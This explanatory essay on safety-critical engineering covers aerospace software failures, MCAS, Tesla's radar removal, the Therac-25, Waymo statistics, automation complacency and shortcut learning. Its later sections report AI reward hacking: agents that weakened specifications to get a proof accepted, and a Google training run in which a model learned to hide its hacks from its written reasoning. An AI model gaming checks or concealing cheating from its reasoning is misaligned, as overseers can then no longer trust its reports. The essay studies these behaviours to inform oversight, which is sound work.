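Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, compiled one of the few datasets on this question. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) classifies 47 incidents since 1962, most of them in spaceflight or aviation, in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused deaths, a lost mission, a delay or a close call. According to the paper's table, extra code could have prevented 17 of them, or 36%, although the abstract gives the figure as 30%.

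One of the 17 was the loss of a SpaceX cargo capsule in 2015. The rocket failed during launch. Parachutes might have saved the capsule, but nobody had written software for that situation, and the existing program did not allow them to open at that stage of the flight. SpaceX added the missing code afterwards.

Another was the crash of a Tupolev Tu-204 airliner in 2012. Its thrust reversers, which help to slow an aircraft after touchdown, could deploy only if the landing gear on both sides was compressed. This was a sensible and very simple safeguard against reversing the engines in the air, but it relied on the gear compressing on both sides whenever the aircraft was on the ground. When the aircraft landed on a snowy runway in a crosswind, the right-hand gear did not compress, so the reversers did not deploy. The pilots moved the levers to full reverse, and the engines pushed the aircraft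 forwards. Five of the eight crew members died.

In 41 of the 47 incidents, or 87%, the software kept running and produced wrong output. In the other six, it stopped producing output. A watchdog timer, one of the simplest safeguards, restarts a computer that stops responding, but it cannot detect one that is still running and sending wrong commands. Prokop judged that restarting would have cleared the problem in only four of the 47 incidents.

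Prokop's companion paper, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, extends the list to 55 incidents. Of these, 85% involved wrong output, and the share involving missing code rises to 40%. The longer list includes all of the original 47 incidents, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings. Five of the eight new incidents involved missing code, including the loss of the Japanese lunar lander Hakuto-R in 2023.

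Prokop acknowledges that the categories are subjective, and hindsight makes it easy to think of code that would have helped. Her classification of Ariane 5 is debatable, because she doesn't count it as a case of missing code even though one more overflow check could have saved the rocket. Her teams also used the incidents they could find and document, not a random sample, so the percentages don't measure how often software fails or how often extra code causes a failure. They also don't show that anyone left the code out to keep the program simple.

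Even if the true share is only a quarter, testing programs against their specifications is not enough. Prokop recommends spending part of the testing budget on strange inputs and abnormal situations that no requirement mentions, and using real sensors where possible.

### Complexity that moves elsewhere

The need for a function remains when it is left out of a program, and someone else often has to do the work. Dvorak and his colleagues found this repeatedly in NASA's spaceflight projects. When a project was running late, managers deciding whether to drop a feature or leave a defect unfixed first asked whether the operators could work around it. If they could, the discussion often ended there.

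Each workaround adds only a little to the operators' job, but a mission can accumulate hundreds of them, and operators have to remember all the exceptions. Operators also have to keep using a workaround for the rest of the mission, so it can eventually take more time than a one-time fix by the programmers. If the fix takes 200 hours and the workaround takes one hour a week, this happens after about four years. Operators could also make a mistake every week when they use the workaround.

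Engineers on the Cassini mission to Saturn dropped a feature from the spacecraft's command-sequencing software. They had to restore it after an operations engineer showed that some scientific observations would be impossible without it. On other spacecraft, designers provided no quick way to put the system into a chosen state for testing. Testers had to simulate the launch and everything after it, which could take three hours, before running a test that needed only a few minutes. They could therefore run two or three tests a day instead of dozens, so faults they might have caught on the ground were more likely to appear in space.

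Hardware designers can create the same problem for programmers. A simplistic interface may save a few components but force the software to meet a difficult timing requirement. Dvorak's team found that specialists usually understand the complexity within their own field but are much less aware of the complexity they cause in others.

The study's work plan described a related problem with fault protection, the software that detects and handles failures on a spacecraft. According to the plan, designers typically oversimplify normal operation and then add fault protection on top, which makes the design brittle, full of patches and very slow to test. The team's report concluded that the traditional separation between normal control and fault management was a mistake.

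Nuclear engineers, by contrast, keep the shutdown system separate so that it stays simple. This works because the system's response is always to stop the reactor, so it needs very little information about what the reactor's ordinary controls are meant to achieve. A spacecraft descending to Mars can't stop, so its fault protection has to finish the landing with whatever still works, and that takes much of the same information as the normal controls use.

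Moving complexity to people can be a good decision. Operators handle unforeseen events better than most software, and NASA gives them some difficult tasks for that reason. But the designer should first check that operators will have the time, information and training to do those tasks.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and an assumed pilot

Boeing did not check this carefully enough on the 737 MAX, which had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings produced extra lift that tended to push the nose up. The control column then felt lighter than certification rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

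The first version of MCAS was meant for sharp turns at high speed. It acted only if the angle of attack was high and the g-force was unusually large. Boeing later found that it needed MCAS at low speeds too, where g-forces are small, so it removed the g-force condition. It also let the software move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

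This design was too simple by Ashby's standard. A high reading could mean that the nose was too high, in which case MCAS should push it down, or that the sensor was broken, in which case MCAS should do nothing. With a single reading, MCAS had no way to distinguish the two.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the pilots kept pulling it back up until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

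Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, but relied on the pilots to deal with it. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that they would recognise that the stabiliser was moving and begin to correct it within about four seconds. If the movement continued, they would follow an existing procedure and switch off the stabiliser's motor. On that assumption the failure was not catastrophic, so MCAS did not seem to need a second sensor. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, partly because airlines wanted to avoid the cost of extra training.

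In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react. When Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the sensor failure that caused the movement. In the real accidents, the false sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots faced several apparent emergencies at once. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

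Pilots could respond as assumed. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. But the next crew crashed, and a fault that a single broken sensor can cause needs a more reliable safeguard.

If MCAS relies on one sensor that gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, a fleet that flies a million hours a year will have about ten false activations a year, and will depend on the pilots to handle each one. If MCAS needs two sensors to agree, and they fail independently at that rate, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10,000 years across the fleet. Common-cause failures, such as ice on both sensors, would make the real rate higher, but it would still be much lower than with one sensor.

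The revised MCAS is safer than the original, and it has more inputs, conditions and code. It compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. Two sensors aren't enough to identify which one is wrong, but MCAS can stay off when they disagree because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

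Prokop classes the accidents as an "unknown-unknown", a problem nobody could reasonably have discovered beforehand. That is hard to accept, because engineers have long known that these sensors fail, for instance after a bird strike. A stronger objection to calling MCAS too simple is that a new airframe might not have needed it. On Kletz's principles, removing the need for MCAS would have been the best simplification. Boeing instead kept an old airframe, which looked simpler to certify and to learn, and relied on software and pilots to manage the consequences.

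### Tesla's removal of radar

Tesla's decision to drop radar is harder to judge, because the company had a serious safety argument for it. In May 2021 it began selling cars in North America without the forward-facing radar that had measured the distance and speed of traffic ahead. It began removing the short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), requires human supervision and now relies on cameras alone.

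Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that sensors of different types can give conflicting readings, and that the software then has to guess which reading is correct. For example, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, said in 2021 that the radar measured height poorly, so a car might mistake a bridge over the road for a stationary obstacle and brake for no reason. In a later interview he argued that every additional sensor also has to be bought, calibrated and supported with its own software, which distracts engineers from improving the cameras. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated overview of the debate from a Chinese motoring channel, reports that Tesla also put a more precise radar of its own in some Model S and Model X cars, but dropped it after judging that radar added more noise than information.

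Invented figures show how that could be true. A camera misses one obstacle in 100 and raises one false alarm every 10,000 kilometres. A radar misses one obstacle in 20 and raises ten false alarms over the same distance. The two fail independently. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects something, it misses only one obstacle in 2,000 but has about eleven false alarms every 10,000 kilometres, compared with one for the camera alone. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms almost vanish, but it misses nearly 6% of obstacles, compared with 1% for the camera alone.

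If fog makes the camera miss half the obstacles but doesn't affect the radar, the car with only a camera misses half of them, while the car that brakes for either sensor misses one in forty. So a radar that may be a nuisance on a clear day can be extremely valuable in fog.

The main argument for using several types of sensor is that it reduces the risk of common-cause failure, in which one condition impairs several sensors at once. Low sun, fog or dust can do this to a Tesla's cameras. Radar waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does. Many Chinese carmakers also fit lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and 试驾备忘录 reports that lidar has become cheap enough for cars that cost about 100,000 yuan. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays the American site Electrek, reports that Musk wrote in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would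 be better than cameras alone, but thought that no good enough radar was available. It also reports that Tesla engineers had warned him that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras.

Sensor conflict is a real problem, but removing a sensor is a drastic way to solve it. The software could instead give the radar more weight when the camera images are poor. This requires the car to detect poor images, but a camera-only car must also do this to warn its driver. Removing the radar therefore simplified the hardware but left this difficult problem to software.

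The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, is now investigating that software. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla developed a system to detect degraded camera vision when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. The regulator identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect that common road conditions had impaired its cameras' view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact.

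Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It has also announced a way of processing the cameras' raw signals that it says eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the detection update or which cars had it, and suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had led to under-reporting of crashes.

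In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of cars at about 3.2 million. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", as well as information on the system's performance in fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for any poor-visibility tests of the system from before and after the switch to cameras. 快科技 gave the deadline as 12 August. In early December 2026, 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation as unresolved.

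As with MCAS, the last safeguard is a person. NHTSA noted that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer see properly, or that they had to intervene. A driver without a warning is worse off than the pilots were, because the car may give no other sign of trouble.

Other American investigations provide less evidence about radar. In 2022 the regulator opened an inquiry into unexpected braking after complaints about recent Model 3 and Model Y cars. Tesla had just removed radar from those models, so removing it evidently did not end false braking. The regulator closed the inquiry, which covered 695,000 cars, on 2 July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes a separate investigation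 into how FSD responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. Radar would be little help there, since it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

The evidence so far indicates that Tesla removed radar, which works in fog and dust, before it had a reliable way to detect when its cameras were not working. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not show that removing radar made Teslas more dangerous overall, and removing it may have prevented other crashes by reducing false alarms on clear days. Settling the question would require comparing similar cars with and without radar on the same roads and in the same weather. The records the regulator has demanded may make a partial comparison possible.

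### Goals that leave something out

A goal, like a machine, can be too simple. Engineers often give an AI system a numerical goal and leave the method to an optimiser, a program that searches for the best score. Nobody can list everything that people care about, so the goal always omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising such an incomplete goal eventually does unlimited harm.

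The effect appears even with two quantities. Imagine a warehouse manager who cares about speed, a, and safety, b, and has ten units of effort to divide between them. The manager's satisfaction is:

U = ln a + ln b, with a + b = 10

Because of the logarithm, ln, each extra unit of something matters less the more of it there already is. The manager starts with a = 2 and tells an optimiser only to raise a.

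| Speed, a | Safety, b | Satisfaction, U |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The simple goal works well at first. Speed is scarce, so the manager gains more from extra speed than they lose in safety. U is highest at a = 5, and a trial that ended there would have made the goal look excellent. By a = 8 the whole gain is gone, and U falls without limit as b approaches zero. The optimiser's own score keeps rising throughout, so nothing in its goal makes it stop.

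Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved this for any number of quantities. In their model, a person prefers more of every quantity, but the quantities compete for limited resources. The goal mentions only some of them, and the optimiser pursues it as far as it can. The theorem then depends on two conditions:

- For any level of satisfaction, the achievable states that are at least that good form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
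- At least one quantity that the goal omits can fall low enough.

If both conditions hold, the person's satisfaction eventually drops below any given level, whichever quantities the goal includes and however the optimiser works. The warehouse meets the first condition because U can be at least u only if a × b is at least e^u. The budget keeps both quantities below ten, so neither can get arbitrarily close to zero. The warehouse meets the second condition because safety can fall almost to zero.

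The result fails if either condition fails. If the manager's satisfaction were a + b, it would always be 10, and optimising could not reduce it. If a law kept b from falling below 2, the manager could never end up worse off than at the start. The theorem also concerns an optimiser that pursues a fixed goal to the limit, so it does not imply that every incomplete goal does harm in practice. A weak optimiser might never get past a = 5. But AI agents do sometimes exploit gaps in their instructions. For example, agents weakened specifications to get a proof about xv6 accepted, and some agents still cheat on tasks.

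The model also suggests two ways to use an incomplete goal safely. One is to make the optimiser hold constant everything the goal omits. If the manager starts with a = 2, b = 5 and three unused units, the optimiser can raise a to 5 without changing b, and U rises from 2.30 to 3.22. This is difficult in practice because a real machine would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it.

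The other is to let people change the goal as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an incomplete goal brings steady improvement if it always includes the quantities that matter most at the time. In the warehouse, an extra unit of speed is worth about 1/a and an extra unit of safety about 1/b. At the start these values are 0.5 and 0.125, so "raise a" is the right instruction. At a = 5 they are equal, and the manager should stop raising a. This guarantee requires an optimiser that wastes nothing, moves in small steps and lets people change its instructions. If the optimiser can raise a from 5 to 9.99 between the manager's checks, the manager will find out only after the warehouse has become dangerous.

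## How can a system that looks simple and reliable hide its failures?

A system can run for years without an accident because another part keeps catching its mistakes, or because a serious failure is rare and has not happened yet. Its good record then looks like a reason to remove the other part or stop checking the results. An AI model can also pass its tests for the wrong reason and fail once conditions change.

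### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing some and seriously injuring others. No authority ever officially investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from regulators' memos, lawsuits and letters.

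For electron treatment, the machine sent a weak beam straight at the patient. For X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which turned the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the target into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it would burn the patient severely.

On an older model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this regardless of what the software did. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from earlier machines. The new design had less safety hardware to build and maintain, and the old software seemed reliable from past use.

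In March 1986 an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she needed "e" for electrons, then corrected the letter. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen and the turntable changed to electron treatment, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that suggested too small a dose. Such messages were common and usually harmless, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The patient probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

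AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first because they typed too slowly. The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it by practising the correction until they could type it fast enough. AECL had made data entry quicker after operators complained about retyping. Leveson and Turner call the user interface a side issue in the accidents, but they note that some changes made the machine easier to use at the expense of safety.

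Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then tried similar corrections on a Therac-20. Its fuses had been blowing several times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. Borger found that the students' typing triggered the same software error, and that the hardware interlocks shut the machine down each time. Nobody got hurt, so the blown fuses seemed to be only a nuisance. The Therac-20's good record depended on both its software and its interlocks, but AECL kept only the software for the Therac-25.

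AECL left remaining software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis because it reasoned that testing and field use had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but Leveson and Turner could find no justification for that figure.

Repairs gave false reassurance too. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a switch on the turntable, changed the hardware and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, received the change in September and overdosed a patient in December. It overdosed another in January 1987 because of a different fault. The software checked the turntable only if a stored number was not zero, and it added one to that number on every pass through a loop. The number was stored in one byte, which can hold only 256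 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. AECL fixed the fault with simpler code that set the number to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing one flaw after another had not made the Therac-25 safe. They saw safety as a property of the whole system in which software runs, so a program with a good record can be dangerous in a new machine. They thought that rewriting all of the software to get a clean, simple design would often be safer than reusing it. The Ariane 5 engineers, by contrast, thought it unwise to change software that had worked well. But a good record is a reason to keep software only if somebody knows what produced that record. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls them.

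### What a clean record proves

The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first known overdose. Suppose that each patient faced the same chance, p, of an overdose. The chance that n patients in a row escape is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, a statistician sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

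The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 500 patients the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%, so two years without an accident could not rule out an overdose rate of one patient in 170.

The rule is useful for modest claims. Engineers rate a protective system, such as a reactor's shutdown equipment, by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. To show with 95% confidence that this probability is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure. At one test a minute, that takes about three weeks. If a test fails, they have to fix the fault and start counting again.

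Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing through testing that a system meets this standard would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered having several versions of a program vote. This would give a very low failure rate if the versions failed independently, but showing that they do takes as much testing as before.

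Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If an engineer has no other information about a program that has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is:

t / (t + s)

After a thousand hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, but only a 50% chance of lasting another thousand hours and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion.

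Neither paper shows that such programs are unsafe. The formula assumes that the engineer knows nothing else, such as a proof or the results of a complete test of a simple design. One of the better arguments for simplicity is that when a system must hardly ever fail, testing a sample of cases cannot show that it is reliable enough, and other methods work best on simple designs.

Both formulas also hold only if the future resembles the past. In Tyler it did not, because operators type faster with practice, and the fault appeared only when they typed fast. The true risk to the 501st patient may therefore have been higher than the risk to the first.

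### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has one of the longest public records of any AI system that can kill people. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates and percentages imply roughly these numbers:

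| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison could still be unfair, since Waymo has to report every injury crash but human drivers don't. Waymo therefore assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human figure to account for them. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The airbag figures include no such adjustment and show a similar gap.

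Researchers outside Waymo have found much the same. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than for human drivers. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

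The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long studied driverless car safety, told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that nobody has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* assumes that human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it does at least as well. Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week at the time, and at that pace the distance would have taken about twenty years. It grew so fast that it had driven nearly that far by June 2026.

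But its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Counting one such crash raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7, so 271.3 million miles can show only that fatal crashes are rarer than one per 57 million miles. That is not enough to rule out a rate worse than the human one.

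Koopman thinks Waymo needs a billion miles of driving to show whether it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the rate he assumes, human drivers would have about ten fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo had four or fewer, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would do that well only about 3% of the time.

Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and The New Republic reports that the company has withdrawn a claim to be reducing them. Waymo instead offers indirect evidence, such as the fact that its software does not drink, text or speed, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced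 the other driver. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies mainly on the rate of serious injuries, which it put at about a tenth of the human rate after 127 million miles.

The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since the two usually have the same causes. It is less reassuring about a fault that is rarely triggered but kills when it is, like the one in Tyler. Such a fault would barely change the number of injuries before it killed someone.

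Koopman also objects that human averages include drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo can answer the point about old cars with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo has no comparable figure for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Waymo's safety record may not predict how its cars will perform in other conditions or with new software. Most of the miles come from places with good weather, and the comparison leaves out freeways. The New Republic reports that Waymo suspended service in San Antonio in 2026 after one of its cars was swept onto a flooded road. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each. That makes sense for measuring past performance, but a new release can contain a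 new fault, and the old miles are only indirect evidence about it, so Waymo assesses each release separately before putting it on the road. Crash statistics also miss some kinds of failure, such as a car that blocks a street without being hit.

On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars are in far fewer crashes that injure people, per mile, than human drivers in the same areas. That evidence does not justify the same confidence about deaths, driving in blizzards or later versions of the software.

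### Why people stop checking

When a machine is easy to use and rarely fails, the people supervising it lose practice at noticing and handling its failures. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing largely on industrial control rooms. Designers automate whatever is easy to automate and leave the operator the hardest tasks, with little help. The operator also has to watch for rare failures, although people struggle to stay alert to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. When a failure does occur, the operator has to take over with skills that have faded. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

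Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured the loss of attention in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed their fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected abnormal readings. The volunteers were supposed to notice any abnormal readings the system missed. They caught only about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

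When other volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the misses. So people could spot the failures, but a steady system led them to attend to other tasks. Even at its best, the automation missed one abnormal reading in eight, which is far worse than most products people trust. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo tested more reliable automation in 2007 and found that people monitored it less well as it became more reliable.

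Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that skills fade when they studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall.

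Given these findings, it is risky to count a human supervisor as an independent safeguard, as Boeing did with MCAS. If a machine fails once in 1,000 uses and a person catches 90% of its failures, the two together fail once in 10,000 uses. If engineers make the machine ten times as reliable but the person then catches only a third of its failures, the pair fails about once in 15,000 uses. That is a worthwhile improvement, but much smaller than the tenfold gain an engineer would expect from the machine's figures alone.

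### Three bugs behind one chat window

A chat service hides almost all of its complexity from the user, who types a message and reads the reply. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own software. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping bugs.

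The first bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how the service distributed requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing.

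On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers that used Google's chips. Claude produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and after this error it occasionally chose a very improbable one. For example, it might include a Thai word in its answer to a question in English.

The remaining bug resembles the Therac-25's, though nobody was hurt. At each step a language model gives every possible token a probability, and on Google's chips a fast, approximate routine picked out the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the chips sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. They didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, which sometimes made the approximate routine return completely wrong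 results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on what else was running and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. They replaced the routine with an exact one, which was slightly slower but easier to trust.

Anthropic's regular tests missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Robustness that helps users can therefore hide a fault from the engineers. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different chips, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Like the blown fuses in Chicago, the complaints were evidence of a fault that the official measurements did not show. Anthropic has since introduced more sensitive tests and runs them continuously on the live service.

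### Models that learn the easy cue

An AI model can hide a fault even when the rest of the system works. Training adjusts a neural network until its answers match the examples, without specifying which features of the examples it should use. If an easy feature happens to go with the right answer, the network may rely on it and ignore the feature its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, describes this problem and defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the usual tests but fails under different conditions.

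Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect a disease in X-ray images. A network that learned the signs of the disease would classify 95% of images correctly at any hospital. But this hospital scans its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a label on the image, and the label alone gives the right answer 98% of the time. A network that relies on the label therefore scores higher in testing, but it does no better than guessing at a hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone.

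Engineers usually set aside some of their data for testing, and that data contains the label too, so the standard test does not reveal the problem. More images from the same hospital would narrow the statistical uncertainty without exposing the shortcut. The rule of three has the same limitation because it applies only to future cases that resemble the tested ones.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues showed how strongly networks can favor easy features. They trained networks on images that each had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so a network could use either half to classify the image. The trained networks classified new images almost perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the digits so that they no longer matched the photographs, accuracy fell to about 50%,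 no better than guessing. Shuffling the photographs made almost no difference, which showed that the networks had learned the digits and ignored the vehicles.

The networks in that experiment were tiny by today's standards. Large models may behave differently, but they do take shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft tested leading models on medical questions that come with images. They removed the images from 175 questions that should be impossible to answer without them. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, still chose the right answer from five options more than a third of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It may have used hints in the wording or remembered similar questions. In another test, the team replaced each image with one that made a different answer correct, and the models' accuracy fell sharply.

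The models did use the images, since they did much better with them than without. But part of a high score came from something other than reading the image, and it is impossible to tell how much from the score alone. Newer models may rely less on such hints, but a higher score on the same questions would not show whether they do. Engineers have to change the easy cue while leaving the real one alone, as both teams did. They first have to suspect a particular cue, which may be easier if people can follow the model's calculation, though experiments on this have had mixed results.

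### A penalty that hid the cheating

Some models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers can also look for such faults by reading that text. When a model is about to cheat, for example by writing code that passes a test without doing the job, the text often shows it. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking, because training rewards the model for passing the test.

An accident at Google showed how training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on the model, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026)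 quotes the results. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the number that the model did not mention rose roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459. A developer who judged the run by how often the model wrote about hacking would have concluded that the model was becoming much more honest.

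Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had produced the same effect deliberately in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Google cites its own accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

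## Can a simple safeguard keep a complex AI system safe?

A simple safeguard can keep a complex machine safe if it detects danger in time and has a safe response available. The approach is attractive for neural networks because nobody needs to understand how the complex part works. Engineers have used it in aircraft and reactors for decades and have calculated how much it can improve reliability. Much of that benefit disappears if the safeguard shares a sensor or a mistaken assumption with the system it protects.

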